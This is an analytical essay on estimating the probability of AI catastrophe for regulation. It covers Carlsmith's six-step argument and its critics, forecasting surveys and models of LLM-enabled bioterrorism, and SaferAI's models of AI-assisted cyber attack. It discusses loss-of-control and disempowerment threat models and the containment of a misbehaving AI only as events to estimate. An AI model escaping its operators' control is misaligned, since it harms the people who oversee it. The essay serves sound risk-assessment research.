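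Kaufman defends the method itself with the example of businesses that estimate how many website visitors will buy something. They multiply the share who reach each page on the way to a purchase, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the final share directly. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader adds that the best forecasters in the tournaments that produced the superforecasters used such breakdowns all the time. Titotal also thinks it would be wrong to abandon these breakdowns, because long campaigns do eliminate most outsiders, even though Trump survived.

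A forecaster might give a 40% chance that an AI that has done $1 trillion of damage will go on to disempower humanity, when the figure should be 80%. The forecaster has no obvious way to discover the error, because nobody can count how often this happens. A business estimating how many people leave at each page of its website can count them and correct its figures.

The choice of steps can matter a lot even within one group of forecasters. Superforecasters who later reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave 25%, 5% and 40% for its last three steps, where Carlsmith had given 65%, 40% and 95%. Their three figures multiply to 0.5%, and the first three steps could only lower that, yet the group put the whole argument at 1%. This need not be a mistake, because multiplying a group's typical answers to separate steps need not give its typical answer for the whole. The same group gave a 40% chance that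 AI as generally capable as humans would exist by 2070 and, if so, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI escaping control by 2200. Those two figures multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline explains some of the increase, but a legislature with a 2% limit would still have to decide which calculation counted.

### Listing what must go right

The steps can also describe survival instead of catastrophe. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying to be reasonable might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then:

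0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%

That leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, although none of the individual probabilities is especially pessimistic. Soares does not endorse these numbers. They show that moderate probabilities for each step produce a low estimate of risk if catastrophe requires many steps, and a high estimate if survival requires many steps.

Carlsmith included versions of the argument framed in terms of survival, but in those humanity was safe if any one of the steps to catastrophe failed. Soares says this only restates the same calculation. A 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 95% chance of survival, and adding steps still lowers the first figure and raises the second.

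Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions. For example, a less competent research community might still succeed if the problem is easy. Suppose humanity is sure to survive if all three conditions hold, and has an even chance if any of them fails. The chance of catastrophe is then half of the 77.5% chance that at least one fails, or about 39%. The same objection applies to Carlsmith's model in the other direction, since some catastrophes could happen without all six steps. Carlsmith acknowledged this in the report and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Soares thinks the correction should be larger.

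Carlsmith also argued that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities. A good model has as many steps as the event does, and treats any hidden cause that links several steps as a separate step. This advice is sound, but applying it depends on the analyst's judgment. Carlsmith thinks that three steps are close to the minimum for AI risk and that six are also reasonable. Soares agrees that some arguments need many steps and others do not, but thinks Carlsmith has divided this one badly.

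An aggregate probability can also be too high because it combines estimates for every route to catastrophe, so small overestimates add up. An analyst who gives each of 20 independent routes a 1% chance gets a total of 18%. If most of the routes really have a chance of one in 100,000, nearly all of that total comes from the analyst's reluctance to assign very small probabilities.

If a probability estimate could trigger legal restrictions, both sides would have a reason to exploit these habits. Suppose an official panel never gives any step more than 90%, because a higher figure sounds overconfident. A developer could propose a model with 20 necessary steps, which would limit the panel's estimate to about 12%. With six steps, the limit would be about 53%. A campaigner for restrictions would instead propose a list of everything that must go right to avoid catastrophe. A judge could spot an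 unnecessary step, but would struggle to say how many steps the model should have.

### When every step is uncertain

A single figure for each step also hides the analyst's doubt about it. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%. If the doubts about the steps are independent, the average total is:

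0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

Most of the possible totals are far below the 1.6% average. Three low steps and three high ones give 0.1³ × 0.9³, or 0.07%, and about two thirds of the combinations give that or less. Only one combination in 64 has six high steps, but its total of 53% contributes more than half of the average.

The typical total is so far below the average because a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. A 10% step divides the total by ten, and even a 100% step leaves it unchanged. Multiplying many uncertain figures tends to produce results spread over several orders of magnitude, as titotal notes.

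In 2022 a health economist applied this idea to Carlsmith's model in an essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. The economist asked 42 readers of online forums on AI risk and related subjects to estimate the probability of each step. The questions differed slightly from Carlsmith's because they assumed that AI of roughly human ability had been invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe, so the results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

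The economist then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why humans have seen no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. The economist concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

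That conclusion treats the spread of opinion among forum readers as the spread of possible risks, a weakness the economist recognised. Readers of the essay also objected to the choice of average. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 25%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%. The arithmetic mean of the economist's 5,000 totals was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

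The random mixing causes a separate problem. In the example with 10% and 90%, suppose the doubt comes from two advisers, one who gives every step 10% and one who gives every step 90%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 53%, which average 27%. Picking between the advisers afresh at each step lowers the average to 1.6%, because most of the mixtures combine the optimist's view of some steps with the pessimist's view of others, which neither adviser believes. If general attitudes to AI explain much of the disagreement, mixing the answers understates the risk.

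The economist admitted that the method fails when the steps are strongly linked, but found only modest links in the survey answers. In discussions after publication, the economist and readers tried several alternatives on the same data.

| What to do with the 42 sets of answers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Mix respondents, take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together, take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
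| Mix respondents after dropping the top and bottom tenth of answers at each step, take the geometric mean of odds | about 7% |
| Mix respondents, take the arithmetic mean | 9.6% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together, take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply the group's average answer at each step | 18.7% |

Every row uses the same survey and the same six steps. A duty that applied above 5% would take effect only under the last four calculations. The calculations are not equally good, and there is a strong case for using the arithmetic mean to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. But even someone who accepts that case must choose between 9.6% and 17.3%, which fall on opposite sides of a 10% limit.

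The economist replied that neither average matters much, and that a funder should plan separately for a world where the risk is low and a world where it is high, and spend money on finding out which is real. This is sensible for a funder, who can divide a budget between the two, but whether a legal trigger applied would still depend on which average was used.

### When the model itself may be wrong

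All of these calculations assume that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the chance that it is not. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only part that a model's result supplies. Suppose a developer's model puts the risk at one in a million. A regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is:

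0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The risk is about one in two thousand, or 500 times the model's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the legal limit were one in 10,000, the developer could not meet it by lowering the model's estimate further. The developer would need to convince the regulator that the chance of a flaw was below about 0.2%, or that a flaw would raise the risk less.

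Flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter for risk estimates. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. Calculation errors affect about 1% to 2% of hospital doses, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. A risk model can also fail because its background theory is wrong, or because the analyst applied a correct theory but left out something important.

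*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts that must judge whether an experiment is too dangerous. It mentions the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge cannot rely on such a figure, because the argument behind it is far more likely than that to contain a mistake. A second, independent argument would reassure the court more than an even smaller probability from the first, because the court would be misled only if both arguments were wrong.

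Allowing for error in a model nearly always raises an estimate as low as one in a billion. The usual objection is that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but an estimate that low leaves hardly any room for the true risk to be lower. By the same reasoning, allowing for error lowers estimates close to 100%.

Correcting for the chance that the argument is flawed can raise or lower an estimate like Carlsmith's. Ord and colleagues say that this correction matters little for moderately high probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That assumes a small chance of a flaw, which is reasonable for a well-tested physical theory. For a six-step argument about technology that does not exist yet, a regulator might put the chance at 30%. An estimate of 5% would then become 9.5% if the risk is 20% when the argument is flawed,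 or 3.5% if that risk is 0.1%. No one has data on how risky AI is in the cases where Carlsmith's argument fails, so the correction adds another judgment that a developer and a regulator can dispute.

### Whether explicit steps are still worth having

Carlsmith says his figures should be "held very lightly." He gives them to communicate better than a phrase like "significant risk" would, and to make disagreement more productive. They do that fairly well. Soares's total for the three-step version is 17 times Carlsmith's, and comparing their estimates for each step shows where the difference comes from.

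| | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total if he adopted this one figure from Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Flawed ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |

The two would probably make more progress by discussing whether people could stop a flawed system once it was in use than by discussing when advanced AI will arrive. Containment also divided respondents to the economist's survey. Those who considered themselves experts were more worried than the rest, and almost all of the difference came from their estimates of whether humans could contain a misbehaving AI. The experts put the chance of failure at three in four, and the others put it at about even. A government that wanted to know why its advisers disagreed could find out quickly and then fund research on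 containment.

The table's comparison is inexact. Soares used a somewhat different idea of which AI systems are dangerous, so Soares and Carlsmith were not always judging the same event. Carlsmith also says that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, which needs questions that an outsider can settle. Some steps also concern values more than facts. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. Some of that gap may reflect different views about what makes a future good. A legislature that wanted to prevent the loss of power whether or not it counted as an existential catastrophe would drop this step, which would make an estimate based on the superforecasters' figures 2.5 times as high.

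Like Tetlock, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities when a decision must be made before better ones are available. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch that destroyed it.

Models like Carlsmith's are useful for deciding what to do, even when people disagree about the probability of catastrophe. NASA's managers could have asked the engineers what worried them, looked at the evidence on the doubtful part and delayed the launch without agreeing on a probability. Officials can likewise examine Carlsmith's six steps and ask a developer for evidence on the one that troubles them most. If a statute set a limit only on the product of the six probabilities, officials would have no reason to look at the steps until the product came close to that limit.

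## Estimates for biological misuse

Carlsmith's six steps had to cover an unprecedented development that may be decades away. An estimate for one kind of risk can answer a narrower question. Forecasters have studied biological risk more closely than any other kind, estimating how likely people are to cause a deadly epidemic and how much AI adds to that chance.

### The 2025 survey

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey on the subject. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then estimated this chance again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and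 under further assumptions about safeguards. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
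| The same, but AI companies protect their models against misuse and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

These answers avoid several faults of an aggregate probability. Respondents have to imagine 2028 instead of 2100, and an outsider can check whether an AI system has matched the virologists. The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers, whereas the two groups' estimates of extinction caused by AI differed by a factor of eight in the 2022 tournament. The estimate also depends on policy, since the safeguards cut it by about two thirds. If the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, that would save at least 850 lives a year on average, and an official can compare that number with the cost of screening.

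The estimate is less suitable as a trigger. It covers every person and laboratory in the world, and some of the 0.3% is unrelated to AI. The safeguards in the last row bind AI companies and DNA suppliers generally, so one developer adopting its share might barely change the figure.

Events in 2028 will not test the estimate either. The year will almost certainly pass without such an epidemic whether the true chance is 0.3% or 1.5%. If the chance were 1.5% every year, that figure would become implausible only after about 200 years without such an epidemic.

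The order of the medians is also odd. The estimate rose slightly more for an AI that passes a written test than for one that has already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, although the second result seems much stronger evidence of danger. The difference is small enough to be chance. Respondents may also have thought that an AI able to match top virologists would help trained biologists as well as beginners. But these figures give a regulator little help in deciding which result is more worrying.

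### The disagreement behind the medians

In a later survey by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the probability of an outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but individual answers differed widely, with a quarter of respondents giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more.

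Even within the middle half of the answers, the highest is 200 times the lowest. Any legal limit between 0.005% and 1% would leave at least a quarter of these advisers on each side. The choice of advisers could therefore decide the outcome, although superforecasters and experts as groups had given similar answers in the earlier survey.

The second survey's definition is broader, because $1 trillion in damage is enough even without any deaths. The median stayed at 0.3%, although one would expect a broader definition to raise it. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain the result, or the respondents may not have paid much attention to the definition.

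Some questions in the 2025 survey confused respondents. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that answers about whether a usable epidemic virus is already known fell into two clusters. Respondents seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures, although the organisers had meant them to. Some also gave such high estimates of how many people would attempt an attack that Righetti suspects they had misread the question.

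### A model of one kind of attack

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), breaks the risk into parts, as Carlsmith did. The model covers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who act without a state or terrorist organisation behind them. It counts an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. In general terms, the calculation is:

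expected deaths per year = people with the means × share able to make a virus × share who would get past practical obstacles and the police × share who try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in such an epidemic

Leaving out the last factor gives the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates the factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates and everyone else.

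The evidence for these factors varies in quality. Education and wealth statistics give a reasonable count of people with the means. Records since 1600 show how deadly epidemics tend to be, while forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record. Case studies of past plots give a rough idea of how long attackers persist before giving up. For technical success, Righetti relies heavily on expert judgment, including the 2025 survey, where even the middle half of the answers spanned several orders of magnitude.

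The number of people who would attempt an attack is especially uncertain. Righetti searched past cases for science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, and found about two in 30 years. That suggests one attempt per 100 million graduates a year. Comparing such attacks with attempts to assassinate American presidents gives a rate ten times as high. A third method, which starts from the number of people with extremist beliefs that might motivate an attack, gives a lower bound that could be thousands of times smaller than the estimate based on assassination attempts. Public records also miss plots that failed or stayed secret. For the poison ricin, they show about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the number of people intending to use it is more than 30 times higher.

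Righetti's final estimate for science graduates is three attempts per 100 million people a year, with a 90% range of 0.3 to 30. The choice of reference class therefore still changes the estimate a great deal, though by less than the factor of 25,000 that Laplace's rule produced for AI catastrophe.

The model gives a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack without further help from AI. Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people plan attacks. Without new safeguards, the chance rises to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the further AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it, so a yearly chance of 0.5% would be consistent with either case.

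The estimated increase in risk is better supported than the two percentages. If Righetti has overestimated the number of people who would try by a factor of ten, both percentages are ten times too high, but AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. A regulator could therefore learn more from the ratio than from either percentage. The ratio still involves guesswork, because Righetti assumes that easier attacks would tempt about twice as many graduates to try.

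That assumption can greatly change the estimate. If the share of science graduates able to make a virus rises from 1% to 10% and nothing else changes, the model's expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness rises, to one attempt per million people a year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. With both changes, they exceed 100,000. A company can test whether its model improves people's skills but has no comparable test for how many of them will want to use those skills to kill.

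The choice of average also returns. Righetti's 1.0% is the median of many simulated results. If the logarithms of those results roughly follow a bell curve, the 90% range shows how far the mean exceeds the median. The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so:

σ = ln(13 / 0.15) / 3.29 ≈ 1.36

mean / median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 2.5

The mean is then about 2.5%. A legal limit of 2% would be above the median but below the mean.

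As with Carlsmith's steps, a developer could challenge individual figures. For example, Righetti's text puts the share of technically capable science graduates who would also get past practical obstacles at 50%, while the tables give 26% or 33%. Using 50% instead of 26% could nearly double that group's contribution to the risk. But some of the reasoning is secret. Righetti's estimate of whether a release would become an epidemic draws largely on private conversations with experts, and the report withholds details that might help an attacker. A court could examine this material in a closed hearing, but the public would not be able to see it.

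### Whether the two results confirm each other

The survey's median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, and Righetti's from 0.15% to 1.0%. The two methods give such similar results that a regulator might think each confirms the other.

The two estimates, however, are for different events. The institute's question requires ten times as many deaths as Righetti's model but includes causes that the model leaves out, such as states and large terrorist groups. The similar percentages could both be right, but neither directly confirms the other.

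The methods also share people and evidence. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey and used its answers to help set the model's inputs. Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) then gave their own estimates, and their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. But they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and figures, and the institute had recommended the superforecasters because of their answers to the survey. Righetti acknowledges that the draft gave the reviewers more information but also anchored them to it.

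The reviewers' agreement is still some evidence for the figures, since they were free to reject them and Righetti had sought out experts with different views. But individual reviewers disagreed much more than their medians suggest. On several inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay outside another's. Righetti also notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of the risk of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. A better test would be for a second team to model the same biological event without seeing Righetti's numbers or the survey.

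### Test scores and laboratory work

The 2025 survey's conditions were meant to help officials judge when to worry. Most respondents expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, before the institute published the survey. Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions. A law based on the respondents' timetable would have been at least five years late.

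Taken at face value, the experts' answers then implied a 1.5% risk for 2028. But when Parry and colleagues ran the later survey, after o3 had passed the test, the median was 0.3%. The two panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about the result. Others may have decided that a good score mattered less than it had seemed when it was hypothetical. Under a 1% limit, the conditional forecast would have triggered the duty, but the new forecast would not have.

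The score matters only if AI helps people do real work. Two studies published in February 2026 found very different results on this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little biology training answered questions on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

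*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory study of 153 novices in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI while attempting tasks that modelled the skills involved in producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

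So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is therefore unlikely for those people and models. The trial can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, and AI companies have released much stronger models since.

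The institute had asked its 77 forecasters to predict the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. There were only 17 of them and one trial, so this is weak evidence against relying on specialists. It matters more to a regulator that forecasters erred in both directions. They expected AI to pass the written test years later than it did, but overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

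Three months after the first round, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers about hypothetical future trials also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues think that the result and seeing other people's forecasts both contributed. Agreement is weaker evidence if people mainly copied each other, but these forecasters also had a new experiment to learn from, unlike the sceptical and concerned camps of 2023.

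The 15 people who predicted the trial's results most accurately had initially given a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%.

The forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in laboratory success would only about double the estimated risk, because skill is one of several things an attacker needs. A regulator could repeat the trial with current models, and the result would be useful even if nobody could agree on whether it made the risk 0.7% or 0.1%.

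### Disagreement about the worst outcomes

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a disaster, but an aggregate probability of AI catastrophe concerns events thousands of times larger. The 2022 tournament asked about engineered pathogens at several levels of severity, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports the medians for superforecasters and specialists in biological risk. (XPT stands for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.)

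| An engineered pathogen by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The two groups disagree mostly about what happens after a catastrophe has begun. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about one in three for the specialists and about one in 80 for the superforecasters. Past outbreaks can help forecasters estimate the chance that an outbreak becomes a large epidemic, but none has ever come close to killing everyone.

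The historical record is better for natural epidemics than for biological attacks. Teams in the tournament mostly put the past chance of an epidemic that kills over 1% of humanity at between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, only a fivefold range. For attacks with biological weapons, they disagreed about what to count. Some wanted only confirmed attacks, while others included failed attempts, suspected attacks, or cases where someone might have used such a weapon if it had been available. Most forecasters counted only events that would have met the question's definition, so for most kinds of attack they started from a count of zero.

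The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. Yet the specialists gave much higher chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 than the superforecasters did. They may have expected the danger to come after 2050. Williams suggests that they may also have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself, or may not have connected their overall estimates with those for particular routes. A regulator's view of which group was more worried would depend on which question it asked.

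These comparisons need caution because only seven specialists answered the final survey on catastrophe and extinction, and the organisers had recruited some participants for their interest in existential risk. The organisers also kept those two questions out of the tournament's debates to avoid spreading dangerous ideas, so neither group had to explain its answers to the other. A larger panel might disagree less. On the existing figures, if a law set a limit of 0.1% for the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, the superforecasters' estimate would be a tenth of the limit and the specialists' ten times it.

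## Estimates for cyber attack and for loss of control

Criminals break into computer networks all the time, but there have been very few biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a panel on cyber risk can start from decades of breach reports and lists of known software flaws, while a panel on biological risk has to reason about attacks that have not happened. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop, has almost no past incidents to study. If the reliability of an estimate depends on incident data, cyber estimates should be the most reliable of the three and loss-of-control estimates the least.

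### Nine models of cyber attack

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, has tried to use the record of cyber attacks. In December 2025 it published a method that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as one of the few existing foundations for modelling AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

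Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. In the simplest, hobbyists send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. In the most demanding, teams working for the most capable states steal secrets from other governments. In another, a criminal group encrypts a small company's files and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues preferred attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help with, so the nine scenarios do not add up to the world's total cyber risk.

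For each scenario, the calculation is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A cyber attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every step, such as getting into the network and then moving from one computer to another. The chance of success is therefore the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones, as in Carlsmith's model.

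Murray and colleagues begin with a baseline, a version of the formula for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. Its figures come from police forces, government agencies and security companies, and most date from before criminals used AI widely. One specialist reviewed each model.

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues use two tests as indicators of what a system can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They rank the tasks by difficulty and use the hardest one an AI can complete as a proxy for its overall skill.

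No dataset links AI test scores to the number or success of real attacks, so the next step depends on judgment. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts typically estimated how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete a particular step of an attack with help from an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and answered again.

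The nine experts covered only the scenario about ransom demands on small companies. Each had to give up to 50 estimates per round, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer the questions as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids a problem in the health economist's survey of Carlsmith's steps, where mixing optimists' answers with pessimists' lowered the average.

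An invented case shows how small changes build up in such a model. Suppose 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, every attempt has five steps with a 60% chance each, and a success does $200,000 of damage:

200 × 50 × 0.6⁵ × $200,000 ≈ $156 million

Now suppose AI raises the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage by a fifth each, and the chance at each step from 60% to 66%:

240 × 60 × 0.66⁵ × $240,000 ≈ $433 million

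No figure in the formula has risen by more than a fifth, but the damage is 2.8 times as high. A regulator who tested only one of the skills would miss most of the increase.

### What the models found

With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing. Expected damage was higher still if attackers had an AI that could solve every task in both tests.

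In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransom demands on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. That alone can lower an average. Suppose the baseline gives a 90% chance that an attack costs $1 million and a 10% chance that it costs $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. If a simulated expert leaves out the rare $20 million attack, the average falls to $1 million, and AI appears to have cut the damage by about two thirds.

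The results are very uncertain. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues give the range containing the middle half of the simulated outcomes. In the scenario that human experts estimated, the average increase in damage is above this range because a few very high outcomes pull it up. The average could therefore exceed a legal limit even though three quarters of the simulations stayed below it.

The results also depend on who answers the questions. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these estimates together widens the gap, so the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. This comparison was possible for only one scenario, so the results for the other eight may be far too low.

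Some of the human experts also gave odd estimates. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI skill. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think comparisons are more useful, such as which stages of an attack AI helps with most.

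These estimates have a clear advantage over forecasts of extinction because they can be checked against actual losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, the modellers can look for the mistake. SaferAI had not yet compared its cyber models with incident data when it presented them. The comparison will be messy, since victims often hide attacks, attackers rarely publicise their failures, and losses also change for reasons unrelated to AI. But it could be made within a few years, far sooner than for the biological estimates.

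### Whether narrow questions give a better total

In a 2026 online exchange with SaferAI, a critic named Fabien questioned the whole approach and asked why SaferAI did not simply tell experts everything a new AI model could do and ask how much damage they expected. Fabien thought test scores gave little information about the likely impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

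SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to think about, and that groups agreed on them more easily. It cited three studies, the latest from 1996, in which people gave better estimates after breaking a question into parts. It admitted that the studies were old and might not apply to its own models. SaferAI also wanted to know where the risk came from, which a single overall figure does not show.

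Fabien thought expert agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow fact and still disagree about the overall estimate, they must disagree about how the facts fit together. The modeller then settles that disagreement by choosing a formula, and readers can't see it in the final figure.

A small example supports Fabien's point. Suppose all the experts agree that there will be either 1,000 or 3,000 successful attacks next year, and that each will do either $100,000 or $300,000 of damage, with equal chances in both cases. The expected total damage still depends on whether the damage per attack tends to be higher or lower when there are more attacks.

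| Connection between number and damage | Average total | Chance that the total exceeds $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | 25% |
| Costlier attacks are more profitable and attract more attackers | $500 million | 50% |
| Costlier attacks make companies defend themselves better | $300 million | 0% |

If a duty applied whenever the chance of more than $500 million in damage was above 20%, a regulator could not tell from the experts' unanimous answers whether it applied.

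SaferAI conceded that its models treat all the factors as independent, as in the first row. Statistical methods can link the factors, but someone would have to estimate the strength of each link. SaferAI did not know whether poorly estimated links would be better than none.

Fabien's other main objection was that people adapt. Criminals will attempt far more attacks if an attack becomes very profitable. Companies that lose enough money will spend more on defence, the easiest victims will run out, and software makers can use AI to find their own flaws before criminals do. SaferAI agreed that its models leave out much of this and said the omission was probably their biggest drawback for now. It doubted that asking one broad question would solve the problem, because experts often interpret even narrow questions differently and might each imagine a different situation when answering a broad one.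 But SaferAI said this might be an advantage, because the average would cover many different assumptions.

Neither side had evidence about which method is more accurate, and SaferAI hopes to try both and compare them. A court can examine SaferAI's detailed models more easily than a panel's overall impression. But a developer who can challenge only the figures, and not the formula, may be disputing the less important part of the estimate.

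### Two ways to estimate the damage from worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI study, does address both kinds of question. It covers malicious software that spreads between computers by itself and destroys or encrypts data. Its main examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms released in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

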